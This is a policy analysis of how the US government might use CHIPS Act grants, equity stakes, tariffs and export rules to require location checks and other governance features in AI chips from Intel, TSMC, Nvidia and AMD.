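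A stronger argument against the department is that Congress has usually been explicit when it wanted an agency to own shares. Laura Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official for industrial policy, gives the examples of the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026). She thinks government shareholdings can be useful but wants Congress to write rules for them. In 2008 the government took shares in banks and carmakers under a law that Congress had passed for the crisis. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2025), federal budget law generally stops agencies from holding financial assets without permission from Congress.

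Peter Harrell, a lawyer who worked on economic policy in the Biden White House, is less sure that the stakes are illegal. He told PBS that the act clearly authorised the grants but the structure of the Intel stake raised legal questions. Tierney quotes him as saying that the government has "colorable legal authority", meaning at least a plausible case, to own parts of private companies.

Congress could settle the matter for future deals. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, has a bill that would write government shareholdings into law, according to Reason's *Trump Keeps Taking Equity Shares of Private Companies* (2026). If a bill like this moved forward, Congress could specify in it whether the government may use its shares to ask for security features in chips.

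Most of these objections are weaker against a governance feature than against shares. A location check is a requirement on a company's conduct in return for a grant, and federal grants have long carried such requirements. It gives the government no ownership or income.

### What each ruling would mean

Judge Andrews is due to hold a hearing on December 10, 2026, presumably on the motions to dismiss. He could rule that day or months later, and the losing side could appeal.

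| Ruling | Government's Intel shares | Power to set future conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal on procedural grounds | It keeps them | Still uncertain |
| Dismissal because the CHIPS Act allows the deal | It keeps them | Stronger, for governance features as well as shares |
| The case goes ahead | It keeps them for now | Uncertain, possibly for years |
| Final judgment that the deal is void | Intel cancels them, along with the warrant | Weaker for shares, much the same for other grant terms |

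A ruling that the CHIPS Act allows the equity deal would help the Commerce Department most, because it would then be hard to argue that shares are an appropriate term for a factory grant but a security feature is not.

If the case goes ahead, Paisner could seek more documents and question officials under oath. That might reveal whether anyone at Commerce asked Intel for anything besides shares, such as a governance feature.

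A judgment that the deal was void could leave the government with more contractual leverage over Intel than its restricted vote gives it now. Paisner asks the court to cancel the shares, but not to make Intel return the money or accept its old grant conditions again. The department would surely object, because it gave up those conditions in exchange for the shares. If the court unwound the whole exchange, the government would lose an investment worth many billions of dollars, but Intel might again face deadlines for its factories, with a clawback if it missed them.

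The judgment might not affect the department's shares in companies that receive research money. Congress told the National Semiconductor Technology Center to set up an investment fund for start-ups, which is a much clearer basis for owning part of a company. The department may still have a problem there, because GAO found that it had created the fund without consulting or working with the private sector, although the law calls for a partnership.

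### Testing a sample condition

Suppose the department wrote this into a new contract for a $2 billion factory grant:

> For ten years after the final payment, the Recipient shall not sell any AI chip that is made in the funded facility and exceeds the performance threshold in Annex A, unless NIST has certified that the chip can verify its location to the standard in Annex B. If the Recipient breaks this condition and does not correct the breach within 180 days of written notice, the Department may recover up to one quarter of the award.

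The company would have up to $500 million at risk, and the risk would last long after the department had paid out the grant.

**Statutory authority.** Commerce probably has the authority to impose the condition on chips made in the funded factory. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, but also recognised that Congress can give an agency discretion by using words like "appropriate". The department could connect the condition to its finding that the project serves national security, much as it did with childcare and worker investment. A recipient would reply that Congress wrote detailed conditions about China into the act but none about what chips do.

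The department would have a weaker legal case if it extended the condition to chips made elsewhere, because they have less to do with the project it is funding. A condition limited to chips made at the funded project would be easiest to defend in court, but it would not have covered Intel's own AI chip, the Gaudi 3 accelerator, which TSMC makes. In a contract with a foundry, the same wording would cover chips that customers had designed, but it would bind only the foundry.

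**Reasoned decisions.** Federal agencies must give a sensible, evidence-based explanation for their decisions, and courts can overturn decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". The explanation must also be the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped Commerce from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason appeared contrived.

To justify requiring a location check, the department could cite the smuggling cases, Nvidia's own tracking tool and the AI Action Plan's call to explore location verification. It would also need to show that the standard in Annex B withstood attempts to extract a chip's key. NIST would have to write and test that standard before anyone signed.

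Commerce would struggle most to explain why the condition applied only to chips from subsidised American factories. Customers would have a reason to order from Taiwan if an identical chip from Arizona needed a certificate, which is the opposite of what Congress wanted from the act. The department could address this by requiring the same feature on all exported AI chips, but then the export rule would be the main reason manufacturers included it, and the grant condition would add only an extra penalty.

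**Contract rights.** A company that signs a new award with this condition has agreed to it, so it would have little to complain about unless the department later changed the terms. Annex B could cause such a dispute because its standard may need updating. Attackers improve, and a standard written in 2027 may be useless by 2035. But if the department could tighten the standard at will, the company would be agreeing to costs it could not estimate. A fairer version would let NIST update the standard but apply each update only to chips designed afterwards.

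To add the condition to an existing award, the department would have to offer something new, such as a later deadline or more money. A promise to pay what it already owes is generally not enough to support a new bargain, which is also the basis of Paisner's complaint that Intel gave its shares away. If the department instead proposed the condition as an Intel shareholder, the second sentence would not apply because there would be no award. Intel would have to agree separately to a penalty, and its directors would need a good reason to do so.

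The **unconstitutional conditions** doctrine bars the government from using a grant to make someone give up a constitutional right, even though nobody has a right to the grant. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received money to fight AIDS overseas to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court said Congress may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded programme.

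A location check is very different from that because it is a technical feature of a product, and the company would remain free to criticise it. A signed reply to a ping expresses no opinion, though a chipmaker might argue that the government was forcing its chips to "speak".

A privacy objection from the chip's owner is more plausible. If an American cloud company's chips reported their location to a federal agency, the company might call that a search without a warrant. The sample condition reduces this risk because it requires only that a chip be able to verify its location. It does not specify who may request verification or how often. The department could reduce the risk further by leaving the checks to the chip's designer and asking for reports only on chips sold abroad. The department would have to be more careful with usage limits, since a rule that let officials switch off an American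 company's working chips would also raise questions about property rights.

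## What could a factory add to a chip that another company designed?

A factory can give each chip an identity, help load a secret key into it and count how many chips it makes. It cannot add a working location check or usage limit unless the designer includes the necessary circuits and writes firmware to use them. A grant contract with TSMC could therefore secure chip identities, help with key loading and production counts, but Nvidia would still have to supply most of a location check or usage limit.

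### What the factory sees at each step

| Step | What the factory sees | What it can change | Governance features that depend on this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Very little | The ready-made circuit blocks it offers designers | Key storage, meters and limits |
| Layout | The shapes on every layer | Small corrections so the shapes print properly | A check that the layout is an approved one |
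| Masks | The same shapes | Little, without new masks | None, but adding circuits becomes expensive |
| Wafer processing | Chip area and number of wafers | Manufacturing settings | Production counts |
| Wafer test | How each chip responds to the designer's tests | Fuses and one-time programmable memory | Serial numbers and keys |
| Packaging | All the parts in the finished unit | Markings and enclosure | Tamper resistance and final counts |
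| Firmware | At most, the start-up code it loads | Nothing the chip would accept without the designer's signature | Location replies, attestation and metering |

The foundry has some influence before it receives a design, because it gives designers a library of circuit blocks it can make, such as logic gates, memory and fuses. It could add a secure block for storing keys to that library, though designers could leave it out of their chips.

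Nvidia then sends TSMC a layout file. TSMC's software checks, for example, that no two wires are too close together, and adjusts the shapes so they print accurately. It can do this without knowing what the circuits compute. Contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing the file to find out, and the file alone may not show how powerful the chip will be, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau (BIS) runs export controls for the Commerce Department.

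Masks are the patterned plates used to print each layer onto the wafer. A set for an advanced chip can cost more than $10 million, so a designer that forgot a metering circuit would be reluctant to add it at this stage.

Each chip first receives power at wafer test, when a machine touches its contacts with fine probes. The machine can also permanently set tiny fuses in the chip, so this is a natural time to give it an identity.

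Features could also be added during packaging, but a company other than the foundry may do that work. Tongfu, a Chinese packaging company, has a permanent licence to use AMD's technology for any customer at plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*. A grant condition on tamper-resistant enclosures would not bind an outside packager like Tongfu just because the foundry had accepted it.

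### Identity, keys and production counts

The simplest identifier a factory could add is a serial number in one-time programmable memory, which nobody can rewrite. It could help investigators trace a seized chip to its first buyer. However, it is weak evidence of a chip's identity over a network, because a smuggler's computer could send the same number.

A physically unclonable function, a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint, is harder to copy. In one common version, the chip switches on a block of memory and reads which cells settle at 0 and which at 1. The pattern differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same each time a given chip starts, and error correction removes the remaining noise. The chip can derive a secret key from the pattern when needed instead of storing it. A foundry can offer this circuit in its library, but the designer has to put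 it in the layout.

A chip can also receive a key during manufacturing, as *A Comprehensive Framework for Building Highly Secure, Network-Connected Devices* (2025) describes. A random number generator creates a private key, which goes into a protected part of the chip. A trusted authority signs the matching public key, and the factory loads the resulting certificate into the chip. Anyone who trusts the authority can later check that a reply came from a chip with that key.

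The factory may do the physical work while the designer acts as the certificate authority. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a design for chips from Graphcore, a British AI chip company, in which the factory would collect a certificate request from each device and Graphcore would issue the certificates.

A dishonest test site could copy a chip's identity during registration and use it to register a counterfeit. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) proposes placing the chip inside a hardened device when it first powers on, so that its exchanges with the central registry are encrypted. A government paying for a factory could reasonably require such equipment.

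Counting chips needs the least help from the designer. If a foundry processes 1,000 wafers for a customer, with 60 large AI chips on each, and 80% of the chips pass their tests, it has made 48,000 working chips. If the customer reports 40,000 sold and 3,000 in storage, inspectors can ask about the other 5,000.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a registry in which chipmakers and factories would report production volumes, specifications and sales. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that new chips are easier to track because there are few advanced factories. A count could show that 5,000 chips were missing, but not where they had gone.

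### Why a location check needs the designer

Nvidia's attestation system illustrates how much the designer controls. Each chip has an identity key fused into its hardware. This key certifies a second key, which signs the attestation reports. A verifier checks a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's root certificate, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the system. TSMC makes the chip but cannot sign Nvidia's firmware or decide which firmware fingerprints are correct.

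*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that attestation does not establish where a chip is. A location check also requires someone to run landmark servers and a chip that signs its replies to them quickly enough for the timing to be useful. TSMC could not add such a check without Nvidia, but Nvidia could probably add one through a firmware update without TSMC's help.

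Suppose the government required TSMC to load an extra key and a certificate of origin into every chip it made in Arizona. To use the key for a location check, the chip's firmware would have to receive a server's message, pass it to the circuit that held the key and send back the signed reply. If Nvidia's firmware ignored the key, the key would have no effect.

A packager could get closer to acting alone by mounting a small security chip beside the processor. The security chip could have its own key and firmware and answer the pings itself. But it would need power and a network connection, so the designers of the processor and circuit board would have to accommodate it. It also could not slow or stop the processor unless Nvidia had connected the two, and a smuggler with the right tools might remove it.

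### Could a foundry check a customer's design?

A foundry could check whether a layout contains a particular circuit, but this would not show that the feature works. The check would be fairly easy if the circuit came from the foundry's own library, because its software could search for the exact shapes. For a circuit that Nvidia had created, TSMC's engineers would have to work backwards from billions of shapes to the logic, which would be slow and might breach their contract. Even then they would not have the firmware, so they could not tell whether it ever switches on a working metering circuit.

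It would make more sense for an independent laboratory to examine the design and firmware with Nvidia's cooperation. The laboratory could then give TSMC a digital fingerprint of the approved layout, and TSMC could refuse to make masks from any file that did not match, without needing to understand the design. TSMC would have to compare the fingerprints before its software adjusted the shapes in the layout, since any adjustment would change the fingerprint.

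Inspectors would still need to test finished chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they evaluate designs and test a small random sample of the factory's chips. It also rates inspections inside factories as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes stricter oversight for a separate security processor. Factories would run background checks on staff and ship parts in tamper-evident packaging, and security researchers would get randomly selected devices to attack. To get a backdoor past all the checks, an attacker would have to compromise several production machines undetected, then steer the altered chips to a compromised test site and hope that the final sampling or imaging missed them.

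A designer could still pass inspection and later sign an update that disabled the location check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors who do not trust the designer would need a way to revoke its signing keys. They could also request proof of which firmware a chip was running, at random times and with very little time allowed for a reply. The factory could do little to help with either, because it would have shipped the chips long before.

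### Adding circuits in secret

In principle, a foundry could add circuits to a layout without the designer's consent, which security researchers call a hardware Trojan. *A Tutorial on Design Obfuscation* (2021) lists this among the threats from an untrusted foundry, along with copying a design and making extra chips to sell. Researchers have developed ways to measure how vulnerable a layout is to such additions, as in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019).

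A secret location check would be a backdoor and a poor governance tool. Nvidia's firmware would not be written to send the check's replies. Outside experts could not test the feature, so foreign governments and buyers would have no good reason to trust its results. Officials could not openly use those results as evidence without revealing their source. Hackers might also find the circuit, a risk Nvidia warns about for backdoors in general. The foundry would probably lose customers.

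### The foundry due-diligence rule

The United States already requires factories to screen chips that other companies designed. It adopted this requirement after TSMC made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that diverted them to Huawei despite a strict US export ban on Huawei. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key component of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty, according to a letter from the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026).

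The foundry due-diligence rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, stopped foundries from simply taking a customer's word about a chip's performance. It covers logic chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or anything more advanced. When a foundry or packager exports one of these chips, the rule presumes that it is an advanced AI chip for a data centre. The original version required a licence to export such a chip anywhere in the world, unless the foundry or packager could overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

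- The US government has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorised". An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, has no Chinese parent and agrees to supply information for the foundry's reports.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished unit has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
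- An approved packaging company attests to the same transistor limit.

For units without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit per square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre chip counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of these chips in one package count as 50 billion. The rule applies to the finished unit because a customer could otherwise order small chips from the foundry and pay someone else to combine them into a powerful AI processor.

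Earlier guidance had treated the combination of more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. BIS found that smaller chips could also exceed its performance limits. It settled on transistor counts and the manufacturing process because factories could verify both without studying the design.

For each authorised designer, foundries also have to complete a vetting form and report every quarter which AI chips they sold and how many. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, finds that the rule puts the heaviest compliance burden on foundries.

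The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Foundries do not need to count transistors or file the quarterly reports for approved designers, so the rule is least strict for the companies whose chips matter most for governance. BIS can suspend or revoke an approval, and might later make a certified location check a condition of approval. That condition would be an export control and would work whether or not the foundry had a grant.

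For more than a year it was unclear whether foundries still had to follow the rule. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of export limits that had introduced the worldwide licence requirement. In August 2026 the House committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked BIS to clarify that the foundry rule was still in effect. He said TSMC and other foundries had been following it, as far as the committee knew.

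The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, but keeps the presumption about advanced chips and makes it harder for some designers to overcome. Designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil can no longer use the transistor count to overcome it, according to the South Korean news report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Designers located in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or with a parent company there, cannot use it either. These designers must instead be approved or authorised.

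The details could still change, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives designers until December 31, 2026, to apply for approval. After that, an applicant can count as authorised for only 180 days.

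The rule is a good precedent for having a foundry compare a layout with an approved fingerprint, because that comparison, like a transistor count, is simple and requires no knowledge of the circuits. It is a weaker precedent for asking a foundry to judge whether a location check works, because BIS chose transistor counts to avoid that kind of judgement.

### Intel's own chips

Intel designs many of the chips it makes, so it could build the circuits, firmware and servers for a governance feature itself. Its AI chips include the Gaudi 3 accelerator and Crescent Island, a data centre chip for running trained AI models. Intel announced Crescent Island in October 2025 and planned to give customers samples in the second half of 2026. Its main data centre product is still the Xeon processor.

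CNAS names Intel, along with Nvidia, AMD and Apple, among the companies whose chips already have many of the features that governance would need. Intel's recent Xeons can keep a customer's software and data in an encrypted area of memory that the server's operator cannot read, and they can sign a report on the software loaded there.

Intel's Gaudi has a very small share of the AI accelerator market. Intel missed its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales in 2024. Even $500 million would have been less than half of 1% of the sales of Nvidia's data centre business, which brought in about $115 billion in the financial year ending January 2025. Intel is much stronger in server processors, and in late 2025 it still sold roughly seven in ten of those that use x86, the type that both Intel and AMD make.

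A location check in Gaudi would therefore cover few of the chips that smugglers want, but it could be a useful demonstration. NIST and outside researchers could try to break it, and engineers could measure its cost and any effect on performance. If it did well in these tests, Nvidia would find it harder to argue that a secure version was impractical.

A check in the Xeon could also cover Nvidia AI chips, because many servers contain both. The two are already used together in confidential computing, which protects data while a server is processing it. A verifier checks signed reports from both the Intel processor and the Nvidia chip, and the Nvidia chip releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). If the Xeon also verified its location, the verifier would have good evidence of where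 the Nvidia chips were.

A smuggler could avoid the check by leaving confidential computing off. Someone who wanted to use it could move the Nvidia chips to a server with an AMD processor. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes AMD's equivalent system as compatible with Nvidia's chips. Some of Nvidia's own systems use Nvidia processors instead of Xeons.

A grant condition limited to AI chips from a funded factory would probably cover neither Intel's Gaudi 3, which TSMC makes, nor its Xeon, a general-purpose processor unlikely to meet the performance threshold for an AI chip. To cover them, the Commerce Department would have to require the feature in named Intel designs, whichever factory made them.

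## Does leverage over factories reach Nvidia and AMD?

Leverage over factories gives the government only weak influence over Nvidia and AMD. TSMC, which makes nearly all of their AI chips, has at most $5.1 billion of grant money left to collect, and its AI chip sales in 2025 were more than four times that. Tariff relief or early access to scarce factory capacity could be worth much more to Nvidia and AMD, but tariffs don't apply to most of the chips that smugglers buy, and the government doesn't control who gets TSMC's capacity first. Export rules apply to the two companies directly, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to using them to require some form of tracking on AI chips sold abroad.

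### A condition passed on by the foundry

A flow-down clause in TSMC's award could require it to take AI chip orders only from designers whose chips have a certified location check. This looks promising at first because Nvidia and AMD have few other manufacturers to choose from. Outside China, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced processors in volume, and all three have received CHIPS awards. If the Commerce Department got the same clause into all three contracts, a designer that refused to add the feature would have no one to make its most advanced chips.

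But TSMC signed its contract in November 2024, so it would have to agree to the change. A foundry should accept a condition only if the unpaid money is worth more than the cost of compliance plus the profit on the orders it expects to lose.

| TSMC | Amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS award | Up to $6.6 billion | 4% of planned US investment |
| Planned US investment, as of March 2025 | $165 billion | 25 times the award |
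| Paid by the end of 2024 | $1.5 billion | 23% of the award |
| Still unpaid | At most $5.1 billion | 23% of one year's AI chip revenue |
| Revenue from AI chips in 2025 | About $22 billion | More than three times the award |

The department has probably paid TSMC more since 2024, so the unpaid amount may be well under $5.1 billion. The revenue figure comes from TSMC's statement that AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 sales, which were about $122 billion. At 18%, that is $22 billion.

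If compliance cost TSMC $100 million, mostly for checking certificates and layouts, $5 billion would be left to offset lost orders. TSMC keeps about 60 cents of each dollar of sales after manufacturing costs, so it would earn $5 billion on $8.3 billion of orders. If the condition lasted ten years, this would be $830 million of orders a year, or a little under 4% of TSMC's AI revenue in 2025. TSMC should therefore refuse if it expected to lose more than about 4% of its AI business.

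TSMC might not lose even that much at first, because moving an advanced chip to another foundry means redoing much of the design, and TSMC's rivals have struggled to match its quality. But Nvidia switched to Samsung for its gaming chips in 2020, and it now owns shares in Intel.

The clause would be more likely to fail if Nvidia refused to add the feature. TSMC would then have to turn away one of its largest customers or break the condition. Breaking it would cost TSMC at most a one-time $6.6 billion, if the government clawed back the full award. AI chips earn TSMC about $13 billion a year after manufacturing costs, and Nvidia probably accounts for more than half of that, so losing Nvidia for a single year could cost more than the whole award. Nvidia could make the same calculation and would have little reason to believe that TSMC would turn it away. AMD buys fewer AI chips and would be easier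 to turn away, but a clause that worked only on AMD would help Nvidia, its larger competitor.

In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that TSMC executives had held preliminary discussions about returning their subsidies if the government asked for shares. The executives may have wanted officials to hear about these discussions, but the sums involved make the threat to return the money believable.

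Other kinds of pressure seem to have mattered more to TSMC than the grant. In March 2025 the company promised another $100 billion for three factories and two packaging plants in the United States, with no announced increase in its award. The New York Times' *Trump Has Made Himself Commander in Chief of the Chip Industry* reports that the administration had threatened to withhold grants from companies that did not invest more, and that Trump had told executives he was considering chip tariffs. TSMC's American customers also wanted more capacity, so it is unclear how much of the investment the threats produced.

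### How much goes through the funded plants

A clause that covered only its Arizona plants would be much easier for TSMC to accept. If Nvidia moved its Arizona orders to Taiwan to avoid the condition, TSMC would still make the chips and lose little revenue. TSMC is therefore most likely to sign the version that would affect Nvidia least.

How small the effect is depends on how many of Nvidia's chips come from Arizona, which neither company publishes. A rough estimate is possible for Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. Each Blackwell unit contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies. When TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, it planned to process 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer holds 60 dies and 80% of them work, the factory would produce 960,000 working dies a month, or about 11.5 million a year.

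In October 2025 Huang forecast that Nvidia would ship 20 million dies of the Blackwell generation and its successor, Rubin, by the end of 2026, and said it had already shipped 6 million. Shipping the remaining 14 million over five quarters would take about 11 million a year. The whole Arizona factory could therefore have made roughly as many dies as Nvidia needed. If Nvidia had a fifth of the factory's wafers, it would get about a fifth of its dies from there.

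Apple and AMD also use TSMC's Arizona factory, so Nvidia cannot have all of its capacity. Rubin needs TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which TSMC does not plan to run in Arizona until 2027. A reasonable guess is that the factory makes between 5% and 25% of Nvidia's output in 2026, with the share falling as Rubin replaces Blackwell.

AMD's share is probably close to zero. Factories in Arizona make some of its server processors, but the computing dies in its recent AI accelerators use 3-nanometre or newer technology.

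| Stage | CHIPS-funded plants | Nvidia's AI chips, 2026 | AMD's AI chips, 2026 | Where orders could move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | TSMC, Arizona | Perhaps 5% to 25% | Close to none | TSMC's plants in Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Indiana; Micron, Idaho and New York | Close to none | Close to none | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Packaging | Amkor, Arizona | None | None | TSMC and others in Taiwan |

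The packaging row matters because tamper-resistant enclosures and final counts depend on that step. TSMC has had to send AI wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company with a CHIPS award of up to $407 million, does not expect to start production at its Arizona plant until 2028. Until then, the Commerce Department cannot use a funded packaging plant as leverage over finished Nvidia or AMD AI chips.

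These shares should rise later in the decade as TSMC adds newer processes in Arizona, but the unpaid part of its grant will shrink over the same period. By the time a large share of AI chips comes from the funded plants, the department may have little money left to withhold.

### A better place in the queue

Factory capacity may be worth more to Nvidia than any grant is to TSMC. At the same yields, 1,000 wafers make 24,000 Blackwell units, or $720 million in sales if each unit sells for $30,000. About 7,000 wafers, roughly a third of a month's planned output at the first Arizona factory, would bring Nvidia as much revenue as TSMC could still collect from its grant.

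The government could try to use this in a new award, for example by paying for a factory on condition that the foundry reserve a tenth of its output for AI chips with a certified location check. At a factory the size of TSMC's first in Arizona, that would be 2,000 wafers a month. AMD might find the reserved capacity especially attractive, because it competes for space with a much larger customer.

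But the government does not have this capacity to offer now. TSMC decides how to divide its wafers among customers, and Intel's published security terms reserved no capacity, even for the Pentagon. The Defense Production Act lets officials put defence orders ahead of commercial ones, but using that power to favour a commercial chip because it has a location check would be a stretch.

More wafers would also not always mean more chips. Packaging and memory are in short supply too, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A designer with extra wafers from Arizona would still need packaging capacity in Taiwan. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from the Arizona factory would cost 5% to 20% more than similar ones from Taiwan.

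Nvidia already gets a large share of TSMC's scarce capacity, so it would gain the least from a reserved queue. If the shortage ended, the offer would lose most of its value to AMD as well.

### Tariff relief for American production

A tariff waiver could outweigh the higher cost of making chips in America. If TSMC charges $18,000 for a wafer, the two dies in a Blackwell unit cost about $750, and making them in Arizona adds at most $150. A 25% tariff on the finished $30,000 unit would be $7,500. If the government waived the tariff only for chips with American-made dies and a certified location check, Nvidia would have a strong reason to add the feature and have its dies made in Arizona instead of moving its orders to Taiwan. The rule would have to count those chips as American even though TSMC packaged them abroad.

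Trump has already tied tariff relief to investment. The New York Times reported that Apple won an exemption from his planned 100% tariff and that he offered the same exemption to any company that invested in the United States. The tariff he imposed in January 2026 was much narrower, charging 25% on certain advanced AI chips and exempting those destined for American data centres.

A trade deal with Taiwan that month tied tariff relief more precisely to factories. While a Taiwanese company is building an American chip plant, it may import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs. Once the plant is complete, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a plant planned to process 20,000 wafers a month could import 50,000 wafers' worth of chips tariff-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The relief goes to the company that builds the factory,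 so TSMC benefits first. Officials could add a condition about TSMC's customers' chips. That would be another flow-down clause, but with much more money behind it than the grant.

Tariffs also miss many of the chips that worry export officials. A company pays them when it imports a chip into the United States, but these chips often go from Taiwan to a server maker and then to a data centre in Southeast Asia. Nvidia could include the feature in its American imports and leave it out of the rest. To prevent that, the government would have to make tariff relief depend on a designer's exports as well, and an export rule would be a simpler way to do this.

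Timing also limits the leverage tariffs provide, because a president can change a tariff in a day but a new chip design takes years. Nvidia might add a location check through firmware in return for tariff relief, since that would be easy to reverse. It would be much less likely to redesign its circuits for an exemption that might disappear before the chip went on sale. If Nvidia refused, American AI companies would pay much of the tariff through higher prices.

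### Money or shares for the designers

CHIPS research money and a tax credit for chip design would go directly to a designer instead of through a foundry. Nvidia's size limits the leverage they would give. Its revenue was about $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026, so a $100 million research award would equal about four hours of sales. Such an award might pay for a prototype, but Nvidia would not accept an unwelcome condition on all its products to get it.

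A design credit could influence AMD more than Nvidia. Suppose Congress offered a 25% credit, and $10 billion of Nvidia's yearly design spending and $4 billion of AMD's qualified. Nvidia would receive $2.5 billion, about 2% of its latest annual profit of roughly $120 billion. AMD would receive $1 billion, which is 23% of the $4.3 billion it earned in 2025. A condition attached to the credit could therefore be harder for AMD to refuse than for Nvidia. The real gap would be a little smaller, since both companies would have to give up the ordinary research credit on that spending.

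The government could also buy a stake in a chip designer. A share agreement with Nvidia could require the company to put a location check in every AI chip it sells, whichever factory makes the chip, and a warrant could penalise it for leaving the check out. Of the ways to use ownership, only this one would bind Nvidia, which writes the firmware for most AI chips.

In August 2025, days after the Intel deal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that he did not think Nvidia needed financial support, so a government stake in the company was not under consideration at that point. Intel had needed cash and was waiting for grant money that the government controlled, and neither was true of Nvidia.

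A stake in Nvidia would also be expensive. Nvidia's shares reached a record $239.24 in October 2026, and the company has lost more than $2 trillion in value since, according to ABC News. That leaves it worth somewhat under $4 trillion, so the whole $39 billion that Congress set aside for CHIPS manufacturing incentives would buy about 1% of it.

AMD is much smaller than Nvidia and has shown it will exchange shares for orders. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI can use them in stages as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. The government could try for a similar deal by promising orders for federal data centres, but AMD would expect orders on a scale comparable to OpenAI's.

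### Export licences

The government has much more direct power over designers through export licences. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China, though both chips had been designed to stay within the earlier export limits. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion in a single quarter and AMD one of about $800 million. The licence requirement could therefore cost Nvidia more than TSMC could still collect from its grant.

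The administration then used the licences to get money. That August, Trump asked Nvidia for 20% of its sales of such chips to China, and Huang bargained him down to 15%, according to Trump. AMD faced the same charge, and Su said in December 2025 that AMD was prepared to pay. The government raised its share to 25% when it allowed sales of the more powerful H200.

The rules for the H200 come fairly close to a governance condition. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has reviewed licence applications for the H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case. According to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026), the exporter must pay the 25% duty, check its customers and have an independent laboratory test the chips, and the rules cap the volume at 50%. The chips pass through the United States on the way to China, so the government can collect its share as an import duty.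 Because a laboratory already has to examine the chips, the department could ask it to test a location check too.

The government could pay for the feature by lowering the duty on chips that have a certified check. Cutting the duty from 25% to 20% would save a designer $500 million on $10 billion of sales.

This would have little effect now, because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there last quarter. Mills cites a forecast from the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026. Chinese buyers are also among the least likely to accept an American location check. In July 2025, China's internet regulator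 summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20.

The larger weakness is that a condition on licences for known buyers in China does not cover chips that smugglers buy through Malaysia. The department could put the same condition on licences for other countries, but many shipments do not need a licence.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would close much of that gap, because it would cover advanced chips shipped to any foreign country, whether or not the shipment needed a licence. It would also remove the designers' main way of avoiding a factory condition, since moving an order from Arizona to Taiwan would not exempt the chips.

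The amounts at stake are much larger as well. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed customers outside the United States for about $69 billion, though some of those chips ended up in American data centres. Nvidia would need to comply with the act to keep most of its foreign business. TSMC would lose at most $6.6 billion by refusing a grant condition.

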